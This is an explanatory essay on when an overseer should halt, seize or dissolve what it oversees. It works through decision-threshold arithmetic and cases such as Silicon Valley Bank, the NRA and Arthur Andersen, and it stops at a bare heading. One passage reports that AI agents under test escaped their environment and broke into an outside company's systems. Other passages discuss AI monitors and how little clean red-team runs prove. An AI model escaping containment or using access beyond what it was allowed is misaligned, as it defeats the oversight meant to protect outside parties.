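# When an overseer should be willing to destroy what it oversees

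## Who can end an organization or shut down a system, and what that means

An overseer is a person, body or program with the authority to monitor an organization or system and to halt or end it. Bank supervisors, courts, trustees, nonprofit boards and the programs that monitor artificial intelligence (AI) systems have some version of this power. Using it can prevent great harm, but it can also destroy something that was working.

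Suppose a bank supervisor comes to think on a Thursday that a bank is probably insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. Some of the bank's loans are hard to value, however, and its managers insist that new capital is close. The supervisor can close the bank on Friday evening and use the weekend to move its accounts elsewhere, or let it open on Monday. Closing a bank that would have recovered destroys a working business and wipes out its shareholders' money. If an insolvent bank stays open, its losses may grow, and customers who withdraw early get their money at the expense of those who withdraw later.

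California's bank supervisor, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), faced a faster version of this problem in March 2023. According to the DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023), Silicon Valley Bank announced on Wednesday, March 8 that it had lost about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds, and its holding company set out to raise capital. On Thursday customers asked to withdraw $42 billion. The DFPI (2023) later reported that these requests came within eight hours and totaled nearly 25 percent of all deposits. By the close of business the bank's cash balance was about minus $958 million, and on Friday the DFPI found that the bank could not pay its debts as they fell due and seized it. The same order describes the bank as "in sound financial condition prior to March 9, 2023". The DFPI was responsible for checking the bank's soundness, so that judgment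 deserves some caution, but even if it was wrong, the DFPI had only about a day to respond once the run began.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks up to $250,000, took over the failed bank. S&P Global reported that the FDIC immediately moved all insured deposits to a new bank and promised access by the morning of Monday, March 13. Customers with more than the insured amount faced a wait for partial payment, but on Sunday the government guaranteed their money too.

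An overseer has more time to decide when a failure is slower. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, the process from the first warning of a possible failure to the closing generally takes 90 days or less when a bank is running out of capital, and far less when it is running out of cash. If the bank finds new capital or a buyer before then, the FDIC calls off the process.

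### Two kinds of mistake

A bank supervisor can err by closing a sound bank (a false positive) or by leaving a dangerous one open (a false negative). A supervisor who waits for certainty will make few errors of the first kind and many of the second. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, advises against waiting that long. Its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024) recommends that authorities step in when a firm is no longer viable, or is likely to stop being viable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery, but before it is insolvent on its balance sheet. Because authorities are then acting on a forecast, some of the firms they close might have survived.

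How often that happens depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the danger is present. Suppose 10 of 1,000 banks are insolvent, and a warning sign appears at nine in ten insolvent banks and one in ten sound ones. The sign will appear at 9 insolvent banks and 99 sound ones, so a supervisor who closed every bank that showed it would close eleven sound banks for each insolvent one. If a crash had left 200 of the 1,000 insolvent, the same sign would appear at 180 insolvent banks and 80 sound ones. The action threshold, the probability of danger above which acting does less harm than waiting, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

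An overseer may also practice forbearance, which means letting an organization continue despite knowing that it is in trouble. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2005) compares forbearance with the opposite policy, prompt closure. Congress wrote prompt closure into US banking law in 1991, after regulators had let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open during the 1980s.

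Forbearance can be the best policy. In Kocherlakota and Shim's mathematical model, banks lend against collateral such as land. Taxpayers insure depositors against a collapse in its value and, in return, collect premiums when values are high. If a collapse was unlikely beforehand, the premiums can cover the whole risk, and the best policy lets borrowers' projects continue even when taxpayers are certain to pay. If a collapse was likely, taxpayers collect premiums too rarely to agree to insure every loss, so some projects have to end early, provided that liquidation does not waste too much. The prior probability matters here for a different reason than in the warning-sign example. The regulator already knows that the banks are in trouble, and the probability determines how much rescue taxpayers would have agreed to fund in advance.

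### The overseers

A bank supervisor acts for depositors, the insurance fund behind them and the wider economy. When it closes a bank, the law determines who bears the losses. In the United States, depositors are paid before general creditors and holders of subordinated debt, and shareholders are paid last. If losses reach depositors, the uninsured ones share them with the FDIC, which takes the place of the insured depositors it has paid. In countries that follow the FSB's recommendation, the law protects the supervisor's own staff from liability for what they do, or fail to do, in good faith.

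Charity law often divides the power to end an organization between two bodies. New York's attorney general supervises nonprofit corporations on behalf of the public and can ask a court to dissolve one, which ends its legal existence, but a judge decides. *People v. National Rifle Association of America*, a March 2022 decision published by FindLaw, describes one such request. The attorney general accused executives of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organization with millions of members, of spending its money on themselves, and asked the court to dissolve it. The judge dismissed that request. The alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the NRA's own members and donors, and dissolution would also have taken their organization from them.

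A trustee holds property for the benefit of other people and can, in some circumstances, end the trust and distribute the property. The beneficiaries are the first to lose money if the trustee makes a mistake, but unlike a bank's shareholders, they can often recover it from the trustee personally. A nonprofit board acts for a stated mission and can close the organization it runs. If the nonprofit controls a company, the board can also dismiss the company's managers or block its plans. Doing so could wreck the company, as nearly happened at the AI developer OpenAI in 2023, and staff, investors and customers would bear most of the loss.

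An AI monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that tracks what an AI system does and can halt it or alert a person who can. It serves whoever runs the system. A needless halt interrupts that user's task, while a missed danger can harm outsiders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to interrupt machines and activities, recounts how AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Perez also notes that any single overseer of such agents has limited power, because the developer, the company that deploys the system and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of it.

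### From delay to dissolution

Ending an organization is the most extreme in a range of drastic actions. These actions differ in how far the overseer can reverse them and in whether the useful work continues.

| Act | What the overseer does | Can the overseer undo it? | Do useful functions go on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Puts off a release or the next stage of a project | Yes, apart from the lost time | Yes, whatever already runs keeps running |
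| Halt | Stops a running system or activity | Usually, though people and equipment may have left | Not during the halt |
| Removal of managers | Puts other people in charge | In part, if the old managers will return | Usually |
| Seizure | Takes control from the owners | Seldom, once it has sold assets | Often, under a new operator |
| Dissolution | Ends the organization's legal existence | Almost never | Only if another body takes up the work |

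TechSpot reported that in August 2026 OpenAI chose to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts.

Much larger halts can also leave what they stop intact. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had found the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020 but required repairs to each aircraft before it flew again. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited.

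Perez, who describes both episodes, also gives a case in which lifting a halt did not restore what it had stopped. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the department issued a second order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Stopping a system can also create danger. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters fighting a fire on a parked oil train shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people.

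In the United States, a seized bank is put under a conservator or a receiver. A conservator runs the bank and tries to make it sound again, a role the FDIC has filled only twice. A receiver winds the bank up. Replacing a conservator with a receiver can be irreversible, and US law does little to restrict it. When a federal official did this at Franklin Savings, a savings association, an appeals court held that courts could not review the replacement. For national banks, a federal statute allows the Comptroller of the Currency, their federal supervisor, to appoint a receiver "without prior notice or hearings", after which the bank has 30 days to sue.

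Winning such a suit may not bring the bank back. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), an appeal does not automatically suspend the authority's decision. Even if a court annuls the decision, later sales stand if necessary to protect buyers who acted in good faith, and the former owners can claim only compensation. The FSB recommends the same approach worldwide. It is practical because few healthy banks would bid over a weekend for accounts that a judge might take back months later.

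The weekend sale also lets a supervisor close a bank without interrupting its customers' banking services. Resolution is an official procedure for closing a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. The FDIC can sell the bank's accounts to a healthy bank, move them to a temporary "bridge" bank, or pay out the insured deposits. An FDIC official has described a weekend sale as the first choice and running the failed bank for a short period as the fallback. If a supervisor closes a bank that didn't need to be closed, a good resolution procedure means much less harm to depositors, but it does little for shareholders.

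Dissolution offers less protection. New York's attorney general proposed to give the NRA's assets to charitable uses in keeping with its mission, which would have preserved the money but ended the membership organization. The judge called dissolution the "corporate death penalty" and held that it should be the last option. The attorney general's claims to remove officers and recover money went ahead.

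### Acting, being known to be willing to act, and holding the power

A supervisor deciding whether to close a bank on a given day has to weigh the evidence and the costs. Whether bankers should expect, months earlier, that it would close their banks is a separate question, because that expectation also affects banks it never acts against. The FSB lists the orderly exit of failed firms among the aims of a resolution regime, and lists as a separate aim that the regime should "be credible, and thereby enhance market discipline".

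Credibility is hard to keep because a threat can be useful to make but unattractive to carry out, which is known as a commitment problem. A supervisor wants every banker to expect closure after reckless lending. But once the loans have gone bad, closing the bank can no longer prevent them, and it brings immediate losses and angry depositors. Bankers who foresee this will discount the threat. The United States addressed the problem partly by giving regulators less choice. Under the 1991 law, they must generally close a bank within 90 days after its tangible equity, roughly the owners' own stake, falls to 2 percent of its assets or less.

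A threat that people believe also does harm when it leads to preemption, in which the overseen party, or someone who deals with it, acts because it expects the overseer to act. In January 2021, with the request for dissolution pending, the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas while announcing that it was in its "strongest financial condition in years". Its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, testified that it filed because the attorney general was seeking to dissolve it. A bankruptcy court dismissed the petition as an attempt to escape regulation. The run on Silicon Valley Bank is a less clear example, because customers feared the bank's collapse whatever the supervisor did, but those with deposits above the insurance limit also had good reason to withdraw before a closure cut off access to their money. Bank supervisors therefore try to make their general willingness to close banks public while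 keeping their plans for particular banks secret. When the FDIC looks for a buyer for a failing bank, it does so confidentially, and bidders must sign a confidentiality agreement before they see the bank's books.

Perez separates three questions: who has the authority to stop something, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Anyone may press the red button on an escalator, which brings help quickly but also invites pranks. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge may order one. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot order work to stop; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do so. People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the others. When Anthropic contested the June 2026 order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases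 but disputed the evidence and procedure behind the order.

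## How certain an overseer must be before acting

An overseer can calculate its action threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let L be the loss from ending a sound organization. Let H be the net harm averted by ending a dangerous one, which is the harm it would have done less any good that ends with it. If the probability of danger is p, ending the organization averts p × H of harm on average and costs (1 − p) × L in mistakes. Acting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

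p > L / (L + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If L is 10 and H is 990, in whatever unit the overseer uses for harm, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. If L and H are equal, it is 50 percent.

Doctors use the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes it for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient and has no further tests to order. In this case, L is the harm that treatment does to a healthy patient, and H is the benefit to a sick one.

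Courts generally use a different kind of standard. In an ordinary US civil lawsuit, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, whatever is at stake. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, points out that for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing, a 50 percent standard is right only if L and H are equal. For example, a regulator may do best to refuse a license for a nuclear power plant even if the chance of a disaster is small. In another of Kaplow's examples, a mistaken ban does 100 times as much harm as a correct one prevents. The threshold is then about 99 percent, so a regulator who is 97 percent sure that the activity is harmful should still allow it.

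### What a warning is worth

Suppose 1 organization in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning sign appears at 95 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the sound ones. Among 100,000 organizations, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are sound. The sign appears at 95 of the dangerous ones and 999 of the sound ones. An organization with the sign therefore has a 95 in 1,094 chance of being dangerous, or about 8.7 percent.

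With a threshold of 1 percent, the overseer should act on the warning, although about 91 percent of the organizations it ends will be sound. Ending all 1,094 destroys 999 sound organizations, a loss of 9,990, but prevents 94,050 of harm, so judging the overseer only by its mistakes would wrongly make it look reckless.

Bayes' rule, the formula behind this calculation, is simplest in terms of odds. Before the warning, the odds of danger are 1 to 999. The warning is 95 times as common at dangerous organizations as at sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 95. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 95 to 999 after the warning. Kaplow uses this form to show that the evidence is strong enough to act on only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against danger multiplied by L/H. Here that threshold is 999 × 10/990, or about 10, so the warning is more than nine times as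 strong as it needs to be.

How often a sign appears at dangerous organizations means little unless the overseer also knows how often it appears at harmless ones. In Kaplow's example, evidence found in 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones multiplies the odds of harm by ten. Evidence found in one in five harmful cases and four in five harmless ones lowers the odds, even though it appears in more of the harmful cases than the first kind does.

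Whether the overseer should act depends heavily on the share of organizations that are dangerous and on the false alarm rate. If only 1 organization in 10,000 were dangerous, the same warning would mean a 0.94 percent chance of danger, just under the threshold. A false alarm rate of 10 percent instead of 1 percent would have almost the same effect. Overseers often have only rough estimates of both numbers, especially for disasters that have rarely or never happened.

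### Checking again before acting

The overseer could also run a second check before deciding. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Another warning would raise the probability of danger to about 90 percent, while a clear result would lower it to about 0.5 percent, below the threshold. But the check takes time, and if the organization is dangerous, there is some probability h that the harm occurs before the result arrives.

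An overseer who checks first can lose in two ways. A dangerous organization may do its harm during the check, or afterward if the check misses it, and a sound one may fail the check and close by mistake. The expected loss is

p × H × [h + 0.05 × (1 − h)] + (1 − p) × 0.01 × L,

which comes to about 4.4 + 81.7h.

| Choice after the first warning | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Act now | 9.1 |
| Never act | 86.0 |
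| Check first, h = 0 | 4.4 |
| Check first, h = 2% | 6.0 |
| Check first, h = 5.8% | 9.1 |
| Check first, h = 10% | 12.6 |

Checking first is the best choice if h, the risk from delay, is below about 5.8 percent. When a bank is slowly running out of capital, its regulator may have time to check its loans again. During the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the risk from even a day's delay was far higher than 5.8 percent.

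The result depends heavily on the second check being independent. If both checks rely on the same misleading accounts, they will tend to be wrong together. A second check that only repeats the first leaves the probability at 8.7 percent, so the overseer runs the risk h without becoming any more certain.

A temporary halt that prevents the harm while the check runs reduces h to zero. Halting and checking is then better than immediate closure as long as the loss from the halt itself is less than about 4.7. That may be realistic for a factory or a software release, but it is less so for a bank, whose depositors may never come back.

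Environmental economists have studied the value of putting off an irreversible choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains it with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or in a second period. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn by the second period what the land is worth in its natural state.

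Suppose development would bring 60 in the second period, while preservation would bring either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. An owner who has to decide now will develop the land, because 60 is more than preservation's average of 50. If the owner can wait to learn what preservation is worth, they will preserve the land if it is worth 100 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 80. That is 20 more than they would get by deciding now, so they should give up as much as 20 of first-period profit to keep the choice open.

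In Fisher's model this value is never negative, because an owner who learns something can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Analysts who replace the uncertain future benefits with a single average miss it entirely, and Fisher admits to having done so. But the value exists only if waiting brings information. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as its three conditions. A bank supervisor who postpones a closure without learning anything new about the bank does not gain this value.

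The overseer's problem also differs from the landowner's because undeveloped land is still there in the second period, while a dangerous organization may do harm during the wait. That harm may be as permanent as a closure. In the worked example, keeping the choice open is worth about 4.7 per warning when h is zero. Each percentage point of h reduces that value by about 0.8, so it reaches zero when h is 5.8 percent.

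### How long to keep checking

If more than one further check is possible, the overseer also needs a rule for when to stop checking. The mathematician Abraham Wald devised one during the Second World War. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see well before the end that one design was better. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to Wald.

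Wald published the solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or makes another observation. Two cutoffs separate these choices, and they depend on the loss from each error and from each further observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The cutoffs move closer together when the loss per observation rises. In Coleman's example, where either error carries a loss of 2, doubling the loss per observation from 0.2 to 0.4 narrows the range of probabilities in which the tester should continue, from 35–57 percent to 41–54 percent.

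Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. They should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

An overseer with one check available can calculate its own two thresholds for the probability of danger. With L at 10, H at 990 and h at 2 percent, it should leave an organization alone below about 0.01 percent, because even a warning would not raise the probability to 1 percent. It should check first between about 0.01 and 12.7 percent, and act without checking above that. If h is 10 percent, the upper threshold falls to about 6.5 percent, so the overseer should immediately close an organization that has an 8.7 percent chance of being dangerous.

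These thresholds don't account for differences in how much investigations cost and reveal. Kaplow finds that an agency can be right to drop a case with fairly strong evidence and pursue a weaker one. The stronger case may require an exhaustive search of a huge organization's documents, while a single witness could settle the weaker one. Sound organizations also bear costs when an agency investigates and clears them, and the prospect of those costs can discourage useful activity.

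### When others carry on the work

Ending a dangerous organization may not end the danger. Its customers can go elsewhere, and its staff can do the same work for a new employer. If closure averts only a share d of the harm, the action threshold becomes

L / (L + dH).

With d at 0.1, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9.2 percent. The warning gives a probability of 8.7 percent, so it no longer justifies closure. It still justifies a second check, because a second warning would raise the probability to 90 percent. Doctors make a similar adjustment. In the formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues, the probability of disease needed to justify a treatment is twice as high if the treatment prevents only half of the bad outcomes as it is if the treatment prevents all of them.

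Displacement can be rapid. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) used Bitcoin records to track trading after 24 closures of online markets for drugs and other illegal goods. Police raids caused nine of the closures, and in twelve the administrators stole their users' money. Total trade across all the markets recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Within five days, 85 percent of the users who would normally have returned to the closed market were trading on another one. In the first week, a single market typically took in about two-thirds of those who moved. The median user who moved had traded about ten times as much as the median user who did not, so the closures mainly drove away small customers.

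If trade is a fair guide to harm, these findings suggest that d is very small for closing one market. Displacement is probably lower in other industries. Joining another illegal website takes little time or money, and these users had reason to expect that any market might vanish. But few organizations could quickly replace a bank's knowledge of its borrowers or a laboratory's specialized equipment.

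Replacement also reduces L, because others may take over a sound organization's useful work. If rivals replace nine-tenths of the value lost in a mistaken closure and nine-tenths of the harm, L and H both shrink to a tenth, and the threshold returns to 1 percent. Replacement is a reason for restraint only when harmful work is easier to replace than useful work. Closure can also push an activity toward less careful operators. If this increases total harm, d is negative, and closure is wrong even when the overseer is certain of the danger.

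### When the possible harm is enormous

The threshold falls toward zero as H grows. When H is 9,990, the threshold is 0.1 percent, the same as the base rate in the example. If H is any higher, the overseer should end every organization without waiting for a warning. Once H passes about 198,000, it should end even those that have just passed a check, because a clear result still leaves about a 1 in 20,000 chance of danger. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes a milder version of this effect in its economic analysis of when an automated system should refer a decision to someone else, where the same detector has to move "toward paranoia" as the stakes rise.

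One objection is that almost any suspicion would then justify acting, so anyone who wants an organization closed need only allege a large enough disaster. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your pocket change and promises in return to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. However little you believe this, the stranger can always promise to save more. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes that a rational person may ignore outcomes that could occur only if their basic picture of the world were wrong, but should still take account of ordinary unlikely events, such as snow in Los Angeles on a particular morning.

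Kaczmarek's rule would let an overseer dismiss magical threats, but not bank failures or chemical leaks, which require no new laws of nature. Kaczmarek concedes that a liar with a mundane story could still exploit someone who followed the rule. A threshold of 1 percent is also far above the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging strange. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks.

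The overseer could instead cap H, so that no disaster counts for more than a fixed amount. That would stop the threshold from falling, but once a danger had reached the cap, the overseer would let it become a thousand times worse to make it very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory of risky choices must do one of three things. It must sometimes give up a sure thing for a minuscule chance of something enormous, sometimes pass up an enormous gain to avoid a minuscule increase in risk, or reject the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

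A more practical reply is that suspicion is usually poor evidence. A rumor twice as common about dangerous organizations as about sound ones would raise a 0.1 percent probability of danger to only 0.2 percent, well short of the 1 percent threshold. This reply works for moderate stakes, but once H exceeds about 5,000, the rumor is enough to justify acting.

Poor evidence also makes it hard for a sound organization to show that it is sound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much an AI developer learns when testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model and fail. Suppose the model produces such outputs on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the higher rate is the true one by 0.77, which is little better than no evidence. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, and the lower is still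 half of it, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. An overseer who demanded near-certainty of safety from such tests would never allow a release.

Better tests could help. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would provoke harm from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. If one such campaign provoked no harm, the odds of danger would fall ninefold. *Removable Defects* argues that detection is practical even at very high stakes because the effort required grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. In its worked example, each independent clear result cuts the odds of danger about twentyfold, so the overseer needs one more check each time H becomes twenty times as large. But independent checks eventually run out. As *Removable Defects* acknowledges, well-run systems also produce few disasters for a detector to learn from, so the examples have to come from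 history, simulation or other systems' failures.

Displacement raises the threshold, but the threshold still approaches zero as H grows. When d is 0.1, H has to be about ten times as large to give the same threshold as when d is 1. If only one organization could cause the disaster, d is close to 1 for that organization, and displacement barely changes the threshold.

A stronger reason for caution is that organizations may hide the signs an overseer looks for if they know it will act on slight suspicion. If concealment cut the detection rate in the example from 95 percent to 10 percent while false alarms stayed at 1 percent, a warning would mean only a 0.99 percent chance of danger. That is just below the threshold, so a warning would no longer justify acting.

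Organizations may also change what they do. A low threshold can deter dangerous activity, but it can also discourage useful activity by people who fear a false positive. Kaplow shows that when a sanction matters only through its effect on behavior, the base rate drops out of the formula. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed

(Chilled × L) / (Deterred × H),

where "Chilled" and "Deterred" measure how many sound and dangerous activities people give up as the expected sanction rises. L and H here are the loss and gain from each activity given up. If sound and dangerous organizations respond equally readily, sound ones give up 999 activities for each dangerous one, and the required ratio is about 10, as before. The warning in the example, with a ratio of 95, would become too weak only if sound organizations were more than nine times as easily discouraged. Most overseers affect both present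 dangers and future behavior, so they need to combine this formula with the earlier one.

The replies from concealment and discouragement also weaken as H grows. When the stakes are high enough, a warning that indicates a 0.99 percent chance of danger is ample reason to act, and deterring one disaster can justify discouraging a great many useful projects.

But L may grow along with H, because stopping something can itself cause a disaster, as it did when firefighters shut down the locomotive at Lac-Mégantic. If closing a sound organization carries a 1 in 100 chance of causing a harm as large as H, then L is at least H/100, and the threshold never falls below about 1 percent. Each closure also does more harm as closures become more common, because fewer organizations remain to take over the work. But the overseer needs specific grounds for believing that closure carries such a risk, because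 anyone can invent an enormous disaster that closure might cause, too.

### When the overseer bears only part of the cost

So far L and H have included everyone's losses. An overseer who considers only its own will set a different threshold. If it bears a share a of L and a share b of H, it will act when the probability of danger exceeds

aL / (aL + bH).

Suppose a bank supervisor faces the full anger of shareholders after a mistaken closure, but nine-tenths of the harm from leaving a dangerous bank open falls on the insurance fund or a successor. Its threshold for closing a bank will be about 9.2 percent instead of 1 percent. It will therefore ignore the warning in the example, at an average net loss to everyone of about 77 per warning. An overseer that bears all the harm from leaving a dangerous organization open, but only a twentieth of the harm from a mistaken closure, has a threshold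 of about 0.05 percent. That is below the base rate, so it would close organizations before seeing any warning.

Only the ratio of the two shares matters. An overseer that bears a tenth of both L and H will still choose the right threshold, although it may put too little effort into finding out the truth. Legal immunity therefore need not bias supervisors toward closing banks or leaving them open, if it covers failures to act as well as mistaken acts, as the FSB recommends.

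Djulbegovic and colleagues include a similar weight in their formula for patients who care more about harm from a treatment than about equal harm from the disease. If a patient gives treatment harm double weight, the threshold doubles. This is reasonable because the patient bears both harms. An overseer has less right to apply its own weights when other people bear the losses.

People who oversee AI systems face the same pressures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as gathering evidence until it is strong enough to warrant intervention. How overseers interpret that evidence depends partly on the consequences they expect from errors and interventions. If an employer's productivity targets reward quick acceptance of an AI system's output, every intervention counts against the employee, while the harm from a missed danger may fall on a patient or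 customer. Employees in that position will tend to intervene too late, even if they estimate the danger correctly.

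## What it costs to end a sound organization by mistake

In practice, L, the loss from ending a sound organization, depends heavily on how the organization ends, though the examples so far have treated it as a fixed number. A bank can close on a Friday and reopen on Monday as part of a larger one, with its customers' accounts intact. But when a firm collapses because its clients have left, nobody is in charge of moving its work elsewhere, and a court that later finds a mistake may have nothing to restore.

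### Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, and its biggest client was the energy company Enron. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes what happened as Enron's accounting problems emerged. On October 16 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. The next day the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, notified Enron of an inquiry. Andersen's Enron team began destroying documents on a large scale on October 23 and stopped on November 9, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Andersen reported the destruction to the government in January 2002. On March 14 the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice.

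Under SEC rules, a firm with a felony conviction could not audit public companies without a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. State regulators could also have revoked Andersen's licenses. In June a jury convicted the firm. By the end of August, when Andersen closed its public auditing practice, its US workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The remaining staff were mainly collecting debts, getting out of leases and defending lawsuits.

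These figures overstate the loss the prosecution caused. L includes only what would have survived if the overseer had not acted, and Andersen was already in serious trouble. Samuel Buell, one of the trial prosecutors, later wrote that clients had begun to leave before the charge, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* recounts. Many of Andersen's clients also moved to the four remaining large firms, where many of its partners and staff continued similar work. But the partners lost what they had invested in the firm, and large companies lost one of only five firms that could audit them.

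Andersen and prosecutors considered a deal that might have kept the firm alive. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors put a criminal charge on hold and drop it if the company meets certain terms for a set period, often about three years. According to Brickey, Andersen proposed one under which a monitor would oversee sweeping reforms. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman, had drawn up plans to replace the firm's top managers and separate its auditing from its consulting. The talks failed mainly because Andersen would not admit wrongdoing as a firm and the two sides disagreed about how long it should remain open to prosecution. In Buell's account, the Justice Department offered such an agreement both before and after the indictment, and Andersen refused each time because it wanted the government to clear it completely.

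Brickey defends the decision to prosecute. Andersen had already received a deferred prosecution agreement in 1996 over its work for Colonial Realty, a real estate company, and in that case too it had destroyed documents once its client's troubles surfaced. In June 2001 it settled SEC fraud charges over its audits of Waste Management, a garbage company that had to correct its reported earnings by $1.43 billion. The settlement included a court order not to break securities law again. Andersen nevertheless promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended over those audits and who had devised the document policy at the center of the Enron case. Brickey argues that the threat of prosecution was one of the few things that could still have made the firm change. Prosecutors also couldn't charge the Houston office alone, where most of the shredding took place, because it was not a separate legal entity.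 They could charge either the whole firm or only individuals.

In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. At the government's urging, she had also dropped dishonesty from the definition of "corruptly" and let the jury convict if Andersen merely intended to "impede" the government's fact-finding. The Supreme Court held that people commit this crime only if they know they are doing wrong and have a particular proceeding in mind.

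The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent. It sent the case back to the lower courts, and prosecutors could have sought a new trial with proper jury instructions. Legal experts cited by The New York Times said the Supreme Court had not settled whether Andersen acted with criminal intent. In December 2005 the Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2005), returned the case to the trial court so that the government could move to dismiss the charge, and no jury ever judged the firm by the correct standard. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, had pleaded guilty to obstruction but withdrew his plea after the Supreme Court's ruling.

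Andersen's history makes it a doubtful example of a sound organization, but its case shows that an appeal can do little for an organization that cannot survive until the ruling. By the time Andersen won its appeal, it had been out of the auditing business for almost three years.

Andersen's collapse also brought extra scrutiny to its former clients, which made existing frauds more likely to come to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this effect to estimate that only a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The scrutiny would have been useful even if Andersen had been entirely sound, so it offsets part of L.

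### How often a conviction kills a company

Corporate defense lawyers concluded from Andersen that the government should rarely, if ever, charge a company with a crime. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) tested the underlying belief that a conviction destroys a company. Markoff used a database of convicted organizations to identify publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010, and found that none had failed because of its conviction.

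Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports numbers from a draft of the study. Of 51 companies, 36 were still trading on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name. Another 11 had merged or found a buyer on favorable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff judged that the convictions had not caused the failures.

This is good evidence that conviction does not usually destroy a public company, but it does not rule out a serious risk. If convictions destroyed 1 company in 17, a sample of 51 would still include no such failures about one time in twenty. The sample also leaves out private firms and partnerships, including Andersen. And prosecutors who fear that a conviction will ruin a company can offer it a deferred prosecution agreement, so the most vulnerable companies are probably underrepresented among those convicted. Survival is also a crude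 measure, because a company can lose contracts, staff and customers without failing.

As an exception, Markoff would keep deferred prosecution for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten. Andersen fits that description because it sold assurance that other companies' accounts were honest, and a conviction barred it from its main market. The engineering company Siemens, by contrast, pleaded guilty in a huge bribery case and survived. L can therefore vary enormously between organizations facing the same action.

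### Deferred prosecution

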